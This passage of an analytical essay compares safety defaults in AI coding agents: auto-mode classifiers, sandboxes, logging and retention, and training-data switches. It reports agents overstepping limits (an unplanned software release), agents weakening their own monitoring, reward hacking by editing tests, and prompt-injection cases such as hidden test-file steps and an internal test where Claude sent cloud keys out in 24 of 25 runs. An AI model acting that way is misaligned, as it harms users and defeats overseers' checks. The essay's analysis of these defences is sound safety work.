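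Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 prompts repeated a small number of commands, a different selection could noticeably change the 89% figure. The March miss rate of 17% for real overeager actions is probably a better guide to ordinary mistakes, despite its small sample, because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than a helpful action that goes slightly too far.

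### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live product's database.

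Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This comparison can't show that auto mode caused the lower rate. Auto mode was still optional, so developers decided when to use it, and many had good reason to avoid it for dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Gusto describes leaving auto mode for work on live systems and checking each action by hand. If many developers do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions simply because more of the work in those sessions could cause one.

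Looking only at flagged sessions could also make auto mode seem safer than it is. Suppose serious unrequested harm occurred in 63 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged all of them. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions overall, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had not reduced the number of harmful sessions. The system might flag more auto mode sessions if it also flags those in which the classifier stops Claude from doing something harmful. Anthropic does not say how many sessions were flagged or what share of all sessions they were.

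It is also unclear whether the manual group includes sessions in which a broad allow rule let the harmful command run without a prompt. If it does, part of the 6.3% reflects commands that no one reviewed rather than careless reviews.

The comparison is still useful because these real sessions favour auto mode, as did the tightly controlled but artificial test with paid testers. But the sessions were not comparable, so a stronger test would be to give the new default to a random group of users first, as Britain did with small employers when it introduced automatic pension enrolment, and then count harm in all their sessions.

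### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to measure resistance to prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times per model. An attack counted as successful if it led the agent to do something irreversible and harmful to its user, such as leaking sensitive data. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against any of three Claude models.

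Even in bypass mode, which had no classifier, only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded on average. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that the results mainly measure the underlying models.

An automatic check can make a bigger difference when the model is more vulnerable to attack. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. However, Codex's check is a different product from Claude Code's, and OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results.

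Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. The test is closer to 72 separate trials than to 720, and with no successes in 72 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. The attacks were also optimised against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker could keep adapting an attack until it worked against the current one. Willison (2026) reported on 27 August, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

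Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the improved classifier with other attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks in this set that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

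Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that average includes attacks Anthropic had already studied. If the unseen set also started at 12%, its reported changes imply a miss rate of nearly 8%, which would mean most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these rates don't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

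### Average reviewers and careful ones

Anthropic ran or paid for all the tests in its August announcement, and it benefits commercially when Claude can work for longer without stopping. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also says that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though those who choose auto mode may already have been more productive.

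These interests justify outside replication, but they are unlikely to explain the whole result of the 1,053-person test. The testers let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. People would have had to catch more than 89% of them to beat auto mode, and no research on permission prompts suggests that the average developer comes close. Even if Claude attempted twice as many dangerous commands because it ran for longer, auto mode would still let through fewer than the testers did.

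The new default may be worse for some people, which the average doesn't show. Suppose a developer reads every prompt and refuses 95% of dangerous commands. Auto mode catches 83% to 89%, so it would let through two to three times as many. Anthropic made a similar point in March, when it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

Nobody knows how many developers are that careful. Each tester in Anthropic's study faced only one dangerous command, so the 143 who refused it may have been careful throughout or just happened to look closely at that moment. Careful developers can return to Manual, but some will take the default to mean that Anthropic considers auto mode safer for them too.

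Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. None of these tests measured this change. If Claude asks fewer questions, it could do more work the user didn't want, even if every command is harmless.

Developers can keep auto mode and write rules that require a prompt for a few actions, such as releasing software to customers. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck about configuring auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A developer who sees two prompts a day may read them more carefully than one who sees 200, although Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts do not guarantee more care.

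The simplest objection is that auto mode still allowed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, made this point the day after Anthropic's announcement, but agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the results, and meanwhile preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if an attack succeeded.

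## Sandboxes that are on or off when an agent is installed

Permission prompts and auto mode depend on a person or a model judging an action correctly before it runs. With a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, even if someone has approved the command. OpenAI's Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code leaves its sandbox off until the user turns it on.

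### One command with and without a sandbox

Suppose again that an agent is fixing the failing date test and is about to run `npm test`. Someone has hidden two steps in the project's test files. The first adds a line to a startup file in the developer's home folder, so a malicious program runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The second sends the project's passwords to an outside address.

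If a permission prompt is the only protection, the developer sees just "npm test" and probably approves it. The tests run with the developer's access to the machine, and both hidden steps succeed. Auto mode's classifier could easily approve the command too, because its input doesn't include the contents of the test files.

Now suppose the agent runs the command in a sandbox that allows writing only inside the project and has no network access. The tests still run, but the operating system blocks the change to the startup file and the upload fails, even if nobody notices the hidden steps.

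The agent sandboxes a command by starting it through a system tool that restricts it, such as Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux. The same limits apply to every program the command starts, including any script that the tests run. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that these built-in sandboxes restrict ordinary programs and are not virtual machines.

The sandbox applies the same limits to useful and harmful actions. If the agent next needs to download a package, the download fails just as the upload did, and the agent has to ask for more access. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets the technical limits, and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing them. The agent can still do damage inside those limits. For example, if it misunderstands "clean this up", it can delete a day's unsaved work from the project.

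### Codex starts with the sandbox on

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, Codex can by default read files, edit them and run commands within the workspace, which is the current folder and some temporary ones. It must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) listed the same defaults at the end of August, and in October Cornelißen found the sandbox still on and the network still off.

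Codex recommends these settings for folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. For other folders, it recommends a read-only mode in which it must ask before making any edit. In a version-controlled project, the sandbox makes the folder that holds the saved history read-only, so a mistaken command can ruin the current files but not the copies the developer would use to restore them.

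Fixing the date test took five approval prompts in Claude Code's ask-first mode. In Codex, it would take two. The edit and both test runs would need no approval, but Codex would have to ask before downloading the package, because the sandbox blocks network access, and before recording the change in the project's history, which the sandbox makes read-only.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. The ratio depends on the work and the settings, but it suggests that most of what a coding agent does fits within fairly tight limits.

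OpenAI's Auto-review sends such requests to a second model instead of the user. It approved 713 of the 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. According to the May documentation, requests still go to the user unless the user turns Auto-review on.

### Claude Code starts with it off

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* confirmed in December 2026. A developer turns it on by typing `/sandbox` or changing a settings file. If the classifier or an allow rule lets `npm test` run while the sandbox is off, both hidden steps in the example succeed.

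When the sandbox is on, commands can write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. Network connections go through a proxy, a program that checks each address against a list of allowed ones, and the list starts empty. The permission mode determines what happens when a command tries an address that isn't on the list.

Sandboxed commands can still read most files on the machine, including those where developers keep keys to servers and cloud accounts. Codex's default sandbox also lets commands read files anywhere. Both sandboxes rely mainly on the network limits to stop a command from sending out a secret it has read.

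Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. These parts run outside it:

- Claude's built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files, and for searching and fetching web pages
- hooks, which are commands the developer has set to run automatically at certain points
- local MCP servers, which are helper programs that connect the agent to other software, such as a database
- some plug-in code, and most commands that the developer types directly

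Claude's built-in tools follow permission rules instead of the sandbox's restrictions. If a developer stops sandboxed commands from reading a password file, Claude's file-reading tool can still open it unless a separate rule blocks that. The sandbox's list of allowed addresses also doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access.

Claude can also ask to run a command outside the sandbox, unless the developer turns on a strict mode. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. Without WSL2, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed.

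### What a new installation allows

Cornelißen compared the documentation for Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot on 8 October 2026. The table combines that comparison with the companies' own documentation. It also includes Vibe, the coding agent of the French company Mistral, based on Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*.

| Tool | As of | Sandbox on? | What needs approval | Network open to commands? |
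|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | October 2026 (approvals: August) | Yes | Going beyond the sandbox | No |
| Claude Code | December 2026 | No | A second model reviews most shell commands and rarely involves the user | Yes, if the command passes review |
| Cursor | October 2026 | Yes, in the recommended mode | A second model decides on commands that neither have advance approval nor run in the sandbox | Only to common package sources |
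| GitHub Copilot | October 2026 | No | Not covered in GitHub's sandbox documentation | Yes, once a command runs |
| Mistral Vibe | November 2026 | No | Most shell commands, and access outside the project | Yes, once a command runs |

Vibe asks the user about more actions than Codex or Claude Code, but its check on access outside the project is weaker than a sandbox. For shell commands, the check covers only file paths written in the command itself, not paths that a script builds. Vibe would ask before running `npm test`, but it wouldn't detect the tests changing a file in the home folder.

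When GitHub (2026) announced the sandbox for the Copilot app on 23 September, developers had to turn it on separately for each project, and the command-line version had its own settings. Someone who has turned it on in one place could easily assume it's on everywhere. But if the operating system can't enforce the limits a developer has requested, the app reports an error and doesn't run the command. That is safer than running the command without a sandbox, as Claude Code does on Windows without WSL2.

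GitHub (2026) made the sandbox generally available on 7 October and lets companies require their developers to use it, with limits the developers can't loosen.

### What Anthropic learned from containing its products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the company's experience with its chat, coding and office products. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The optional sandbox that Anthropic added in 2025 cut approval prompts by 84%.

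That figure measures a reduction in interruptions, not accidents. It also depends on letting sandboxed commands run without asking, which the December documentation describes as an option. When that option is off, the commands go through the usual permission checks.

Auto mode has since removed most prompts for people who don't use the sandbox. Turning the sandbox on now adds little convenience, so the remaining reason to do it is protection against accidents that a developer may never have had. That probably makes people more likely to leave it off.

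In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested what happens when an attacker's instructions come through the user. In an internal exercise, the researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but asked it to read the keys to a cloud account and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

This was one prompt, tried before auto mode came out, so 24 in 25 is not a general failure rate. But a better classifier may not fix the weakness it shows, because Anthropic's model-based checks look for actions the user didn't ask for, and here the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network would have worked. More broadly, it advises first limiting what an agent can reach, then using training and classifiers to influence what it does within those limits.

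Anthropic also recommends stronger isolation for people who are less able to judge an agent's actions. Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, always runs code in a virtual machine because people who don't program can't be expected to evaluate shell commands. Claude Code gives more control to developers, who can be expected to evaluate them.

Anthropic's later test with paid testers weakens that distinction, because most of them approved a clearly dangerous command during a coding task.

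Anthropic's advice is also stricter than its default. The May post describes auto mode as one layer of defence "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one", though it adds that auto mode is meant to compensate where such limits aren't available. The sandbox is available on Mac and Linux, but a new installation of Claude Code there still starts with auto mode on and the sandbox off.

### Fixed limits or a model's judgement

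When Anthropic released auto mode in March, Willison was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection, because a model's answers are not fully predictable. Willison wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. In November, Willison (2026) argued again in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that a sandbox protects the user without depending on any model's judgement.

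A sandbox's predictability matters most when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that in one prompt injection test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them. A sandbox that blocks a network address blocks it on every attempt, regardless of how the attacker words the prompt.

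A reviewing model can also judge only the information it is given. In August, Willison described a package with instructions for the agent to download some model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. Fetching files before a test is ordinary, so Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop the attack.

Even with a sandbox, safety in this example depends on someone's judgement. If the network is off, the agent has to ask before it can download the tool. If the user or a reviewing model then lets the command run outside the sandbox, the malicious tool gets full access.

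Cursor's default may work better in this case. It leaves common package sources open, so an installation can finish inside the sandbox while other addresses stay blocked. But data could leave through any open address. Anthropic advises treating an allowed address as permission to use everything it offers, including uploads.

Fixed limits are therefore more dependable mainly for work that can stay inside them, which was about 93% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot. The other 7% still needed a judgement and probably included many of the riskiest actions, because those were the ones that could affect something outside the project.

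OpenAI reports that, in artificial test cases, Auto-review refused 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data, and 90.3% of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it, however, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

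Willison accepts that the automatic checks in Claude Code and Codex seem to work well, but argues that sandboxes matter more for cheaper models and models that run on a developer's own computer. These models make more mistakes and are easier to manipulate, while a sandbox applies the same limits to any model. Willison made this argument while announcing a set of sandbox tools, so it also helps promote them. The tools let commands read only the folders the user has chosen to share, which is much stricter than the default reading limits in Codex or Claude Code.

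Sandboxes have had flaws too. Anthropic says the flaws in its own were in the parts it built itself, not in the long-established ones. Users can't easily check whether this is true of other products. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a note on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) complained that makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them.

Yegge (2026), in contrast, expects containment to become less useful as models improve. In *Fences, not Sandboxes*, Yegge describes running 50 to 60 agents to build a video game, and thinks tight restrictions suit weaker models but will soon get in the way of the work stronger ones can do. Yegge predicts that AI will be governed by laws rather than by programs that try to contain it.

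Yegge's experience is a reason to keep the limits for now. Every time the Fable agents, which ran on Anthropic's most capable widely available model at the time, were left to work overnight, they made at least one terrible decision. One agent published an unplanned release of a software tool, and the release caused problems for everyone using it. A sandbox might not have prevented that, because an agent whose job includes publishing software needs access to the place where it publishes.

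### Broken tools and full access

The main drawback of turning a sandbox on by default is that it interrupts ordinary work. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the actions that Codex's sandbox blocked were often mundane network requests or simple Python scripts. Each blocked action had to wait for approval, so a developer who left a long job running might return to find it had stopped at the first download.

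Some users respond by switching to full access, which removes the limits on both files and the network. Others write broad rules that let commands run outside the sandbox. At OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python", the same rule that weakens Claude Code's permission prompts. One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

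Codex makes full access easy to choose. One option, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, turns off both the sandbox and the approval requests. The name is a clear warning, but users can type `--yolo` instead. In the May documentation, the option also switches web search from stored results to live pages by default, which exposes the agent to more untrusted text.

Narrower exceptions take more work. A developer can add one folder to the places Codex may write, or allow one kind of command to run outside the sandbox. To open the network to only a few addresses, the developer has to turn on both network access and a separate filter, because network access alone opens every address. Someone who only wants a download to work may leave the filter off, much as MongoDB users who needed to connect one other computer could end up accepting connections from every network.

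Codex's sandbox works immediately on a Mac, but on Linux OpenAI advises users to install bubblewrap first, and some versions of Linux also need a change to a system security setting. The sandbox may not work at all inside Docker, which many developers use to run software in isolated containers. In that case, OpenAI advises developers to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex inside it with full access. That can be safe if the developer sets up the container carefully, but a malicious project could still steal anything in the container, including the developer's Codex login.

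Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, so the product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. The company then moved the agent out and used the virtual machine only for the code that the agent runs. Businesses also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

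OpenAI doesn't report how many Codex users have switched to full access, so it is unclear how much this weakens the protection of having the sandbox on by default. Auto-review gives users less reason to switch, because it keeps the sandbox and removes most of the waiting. By the end of April, auto-review accounted for most use of Codex's desktop app within OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed. But OpenAI built auto-review, and users elsewhere may be less willing than its employees to let a second model decide what leaves the sandbox.

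## What is recorded unless someone changes the setting

An agent works just as well without a log, so its developer doesn't notice that the log is missing until something has gone wrong and someone needs to know what the agent did. Turning the log on then won't recover the missing records. By contrast, a developer whose sandbox blocks a download finds out within seconds and can change the setting.

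Developers will probably leave logging defaults unchanged for longer than most other defaults, because logging rarely interrupts their work, whether it is on or off. Users who loosened the defaults in MongoDB, Jupyter or an agent's sandbox mostly did so because those defaults interrupted them. This prediction comes from general research on defaults, not from measurements of what developers do with their log settings.

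How long a program keeps its log is also a default setting, and it matters as much as whether logging is on. If the program deletes its log after 30 days and the owner discovers a problem on day 40, the owner is no better off than if logging had been off.

### What a log of an agent's work can hold

A developer's agent runs `npm test` on a project with malicious steps hidden in its test files. Three weeks later, the developer finds a strange line in a startup file and wants to know where it came from. A complete log of the agent's session would hold five kinds of record.

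| Record | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Fix the failing date test" | What the developer asked for |
| Tool call | `npm test`, with the time | Which command ran, and when |
| Approval | Allowed by a saved rule | Whether a person, a rule or a second model let it run |
| Result | "12 tests passed" | What the agent got back |
| Written reasoning | "I'll run the tests to confirm the fix" | Why the agent chose the command |

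None of these mentions the startup file, because the test script changed it and the agent's log records only the command that started the script. The developer could still use the log to narrow the search to one project and one minute, and then read the test files.

The log events that Codex can export show whether each approval decision came from the user or from the configuration, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. This is very useful for judging permission defaults. The same distinction would have made Anthropic's comparison of manual and auto mode sessions easier to interpret.

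Written reasoning is the least reliable of the five. It can suggest whether the agent misread its task or followed a hidden instruction, but it may omit what led the agent to act.

### The log that exposed an email intrusion

The best-documented case of a poor logging default comes from Microsoft's cloud email. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to China, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group could pass as a legitimate user because it had a key that Microsoft used to sign proof of identity. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of US officials and outside experts that investigated major security failures.

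The State Department was the first victim to notice. Its security staff saw unusual activity on 15 June, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule analysed a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailboxes. The department had that log only because it had bought a premium licence, so customers without one could not have written the same rule.

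The staff also had to act on the log. They investigated even though the activity could have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before, and they contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft then identified the 21 other organisations. A customer that had the log but didn't check it at the time could only have used it afterwards, to work out which emails the attackers had read.

Microsoft changed its defaults in July 2023. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of record at no extra cost. It also doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and a 30-day log would have lost the first 12 days of a six-week intrusion by the time the intrusion ended.

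The longer retention had arrived by October, but Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) reported one security specialist's warning that the mailbox log would not reach standard customers until September 2024. After a six-month pilot, Microsoft automatically turned on the new logs for every US federal agency that used its audit service, regardless of the agency's licence, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. But two logs of what people search for in mailboxes and shared files stayed off by default, although Microsoft called them critical for capturing attackers' behaviour.

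Microsoft had gaps in its own records too. It said in September 2023 that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of how the attackers took the key. The board found in its report that Microsoft still didn't know how or when they had taken it.

The board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of audit logs by default and without extra charge. Not all AI companies have followed that advice. OpenAI offers its compliance logs to organisations on its Enterprise and Edu plans, and its description of the Codex plans lists audit logs under those two but not under the cheaper Business plan. A small company can still collect Codex's events itself, but someone has to decide to do so before an incident happens.

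### What AI tools keep, and where

An agent's records can be stored on the user's machine, with the vendor, or in a log system that the user's employer runs. The table shows the first two, as the vendors' documentation describes them.

| Tool | On the user's machine by default | With the vendor by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Session transcripts in plain text, for 30 days | Personal plans: session data for 30 days, or five years if the user allows training |
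| Codex | Session transcripts, with an optional limit on file size | Anonymous usage data; with an API key, also prompts and responses for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | No trace file, since traces go to OpenAI | Traces that include the inputs and outputs of models and tools |
| OpenAI's API | Only what the developer's own program saves | Prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and longer for some features |
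| Inspect | A log of every evaluation | Whatever the provider of the tested model keeps |

Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code keeps local transcripts so that people can resume a session. These transcripts are also the most complete record of a session that most developers have. A developer who discovers a problem five weeks after a session will find that the transcript is gone, unless they had already lengthened the retention period in a settings file.

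For business customers, the same page gives Anthropic's standard retention period as 30 days. According to Anthropic's newer *API and data retention*, the company by default does not keep prompts and responses sent through its API, except for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which require 30 days' retention. But its Compliance API, which gives organisations access to records of their members' use, stores transcripts of local Claude Code sessions for six years unless the organisation has set a different limit. An employee's own copy could therefore disappear after 30 days while another remains for six years.

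Neither Claude Code nor Codex sends events to an employer's log system until someone sets it up. Even then, Claude Code's export by default includes the length of each prompt but not its text, and omits the details of tool calls. An investigator could see that Claude ran a shell command and whether someone approved it, but `npm test` and a command that uploads passwords would look alike. Administrators have to turn on these details separately, and Claude's extended reasoning is left out of the export whatever settings they choose.

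A downloaded project can turn off Claude Code's log export if the developer enabled it only in a personal settings file. Administrators can prevent this by configuring the export centrally. Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn the export on or send it somewhere new. Codex ignores all of a project's log settings, but OpenAI warns that its command-line version can't deliver events to the employer's system when network access is off. A company that keeps network access off for safety has to make an exception for its logs.

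Unlike the coding agents' exports, tracing in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, is on unless the developer turns it off, and it sends content to OpenAI by default. OpenAI's *Tracing* guide for the SDK describes a trace as a record of everything in an agent's run, including model responses and tool calls. If a travel company builds a booking assistant with the SDK, the traces will by default contain customers' messages and whatever the assistant looked up in the company's database. OpenAI's *Tracing* page for its hosted Agents API, a separate product, describes tracing as on by default there too.

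OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days to enforce its rules. These logs can include prompts and responses. The Responses API, which many agents use, also stores responses for at least 30 days by default so that developers can refer back to them. Other features, such as saved conversations, keep data until someone deletes it.

Because there are so many separate records, turning one off can leave another on. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the Agents SDK describes disabling traces and then setting two more options to stop the SDK from logging model and tool data. The traces disappeared, but the data still showed up in the logs on OpenAI's website, probably because those options control what the SDK writes locally, while the API was storing the responses separately.

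Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute for testing AI models, records the most by default. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log of each question, the model's output and the score for every evaluation, and still writes a log when a run fails. The logs can reach several gigabytes, so Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors. Full logging is an easier choice for Inspect than for a coding agent because people run evaluations to get a record, and test questions seldom contain a customer's data.

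An agent running with the developer's access may be able to edit or delete a log on the developer's machine, and OpenAI has reported agents that weakened their own monitoring. The vendor's copy is harder to tamper with, but a customer may not be able to read it. The most useful copy for reconstructing an incident is one that the employer controls and the agent can't change, but neither coding agent creates one by default.

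### Reasons to record less

An agent's log is unusually sensitive because it contains whatever the agent read, so keeping every log forever is not the best default. If Claude Code opens a file of passwords while looking for a setting, the passwords can end up in a plain-text transcript in the developer's home folder. Even a sandboxed command can normally read that folder, so a malicious instruction in a later session could make the agent search old transcripts for secrets, and a longer retention period leaves more transcripts to search.

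Automatically removing secrets gives only partial protection. When a user agrees to share a transcript with Anthropic after a satisfaction survey, Claude Code removes keys that match known patterns before uploading it, but sends source code and file contents as they are. A password that looks like an ordinary word would probably remain in the upload. OpenAI advises companies to treat all tool arguments and outputs as sensitive and to limit how long they keep them.

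Keeping logs for less time can also cost money. When Microsoft expanded its standard logs, it offered the new retention periods of 7 and 30 days only to customers with the premium service.

Logs also reveal information about the people who use the agent. When a user is signed in with a Claude account, each event that Claude Code exports includes their email address, so that a security team can trace a harmful command to its session. A manager can use the same data to see who started work late or asked for help most often. Anthropic's guide suggests alerts for unusually high numbers of sessions from specific users, which could indicate a stolen account or just a busy colleague. Claude Code leaves out the text of prompts by default, which limits this intrusion but makes the log less useful after an accident.

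Vendors have a safety reason to keep data that many customers want deleted. Someone planning a cyberattack might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and each request could look innocent alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers 30 days of data essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, and expected its retention requirement to be unpopular. OpenAI was then testing an alternative, now offered to approved customers, in which the content stays under the customer's control and OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal. If this detects attacks as well as storing conversations does, it would remove much of the conflict between privacy and safety, but neither company has published a comparison.

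Providers can also keep data beyond the usual retention period. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". In 2025 an American court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Anthropic can keep sessions for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

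### Whose benefit a data default serves

A company can later use its records for a purpose other than the one it collected them for. Until 2025, Anthropic did not generally train its models on consumers' conversations. That August, it announced that it would start training on new chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users who allowed it. Existing users saw a window with a prominent "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch that permitted training and was on by default.

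Anyone who clicked "Accept" without touching the switch agreed to training and to a retention period of five years instead of 30 days. The setting was not strictly a default, since people who ignored the window would eventually have had to answer it to keep using Claude.

Anthropic says the longer retention period supports model development and safety improvements. Both could benefit users, but a user who turns the training switch off gets the same improved model with shorter retention, and so has little personal reason to leave it on. Automatic enrolment in a pension is easier to defend, because the money goes into the worker's own account. The training switch is more like organ donation, where accepting the default mainly helps others, except that Anthropic set this default and also gains commercially from it.

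The switch started in the "on" position, and a window without a preselected answer would have given better evidence of what users wanted. A supporter could reply that the choice was visible, that people can change it at any time, and that a model trained on real coding sessions may make fewer dangerous mistakes. These are fair reasons to ask users, but none of them required the switch to start on.

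Business accounts kept the opposite default, under which Anthropic doesn't train on their code or prompts unless they choose to provide them. OpenAI has had the same rule for its API since March 2023. Treating personal and business accounts differently is hard to justify by how sensitive the data is, because a freelance programmer on a personal plan may be working on the same client's code as an employee on a business plan. The difference probably has more to do with the fact that companies have lawyers who read the terms and can switch providers.

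Anthropic has also changed its terms for feedback from Claude Code users. In an earlier version of its *Data usage* page, it promised to keep transcripts sent as feedback for only 30 days and not to train generative models on them. The later version extends the period to five years and allows Anthropic to use the feedback to improve its products and services.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The company that provides such a system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period (Articles 19 and 26).

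High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers uses in listed areas, such as choosing between job applicants, marking exams, assessing credit and some police work. The second covers AI safety components in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. Amendments agreed in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

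A coding agent that fixes a date test is not high-risk merely because it is an agent. But a tool that a company builds with the Agents SDK to rank job applicants is high-risk, and so is an AI system that evaluates the company's developers from their session logs, because the list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers. A company using either system could not rely on a 30-day default for logs it has to keep.

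The Act is much more specific about how long logs must be kept than about what they must contain. Logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but Article 12 lists particular items only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a police database. These items include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify whether a log must contain prompts, approvals or written reasoning. A provider could keep six months of records that show when an agent acted but not what it did, but would have to argue that those records were enough to identify risks.

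## Defaults inside AI laboratories: training runs, monitoring and internal agents

AI companies also have defaults for their own work, such as what the programs that train a model can read and which checks apply to the agents staff use. A few engineers write these settings into the build pipeline, and every later training run or code change inherits them.

A faulty default in a training run can go unnoticed for a long time, because the run usually finishes normally and produces a model that works. The error can then affect several models without anyone having chosen the setting. By contrast, users noticed when Jupyter began asking for a password because they could no longer open their notebooks.

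Fixing the code doesn't fix models that have already learned from the error. It may not protect later models either, because companies train new models partly on text from old ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says its model Claude Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones.

### Reward and written reasoning

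In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program called a reward function scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task as intended. For example, a model that has to fix a failing date test might edit the test so that it always passes. If the reward function only checks whether the test passes, this shortcut scores as high as a real repair.

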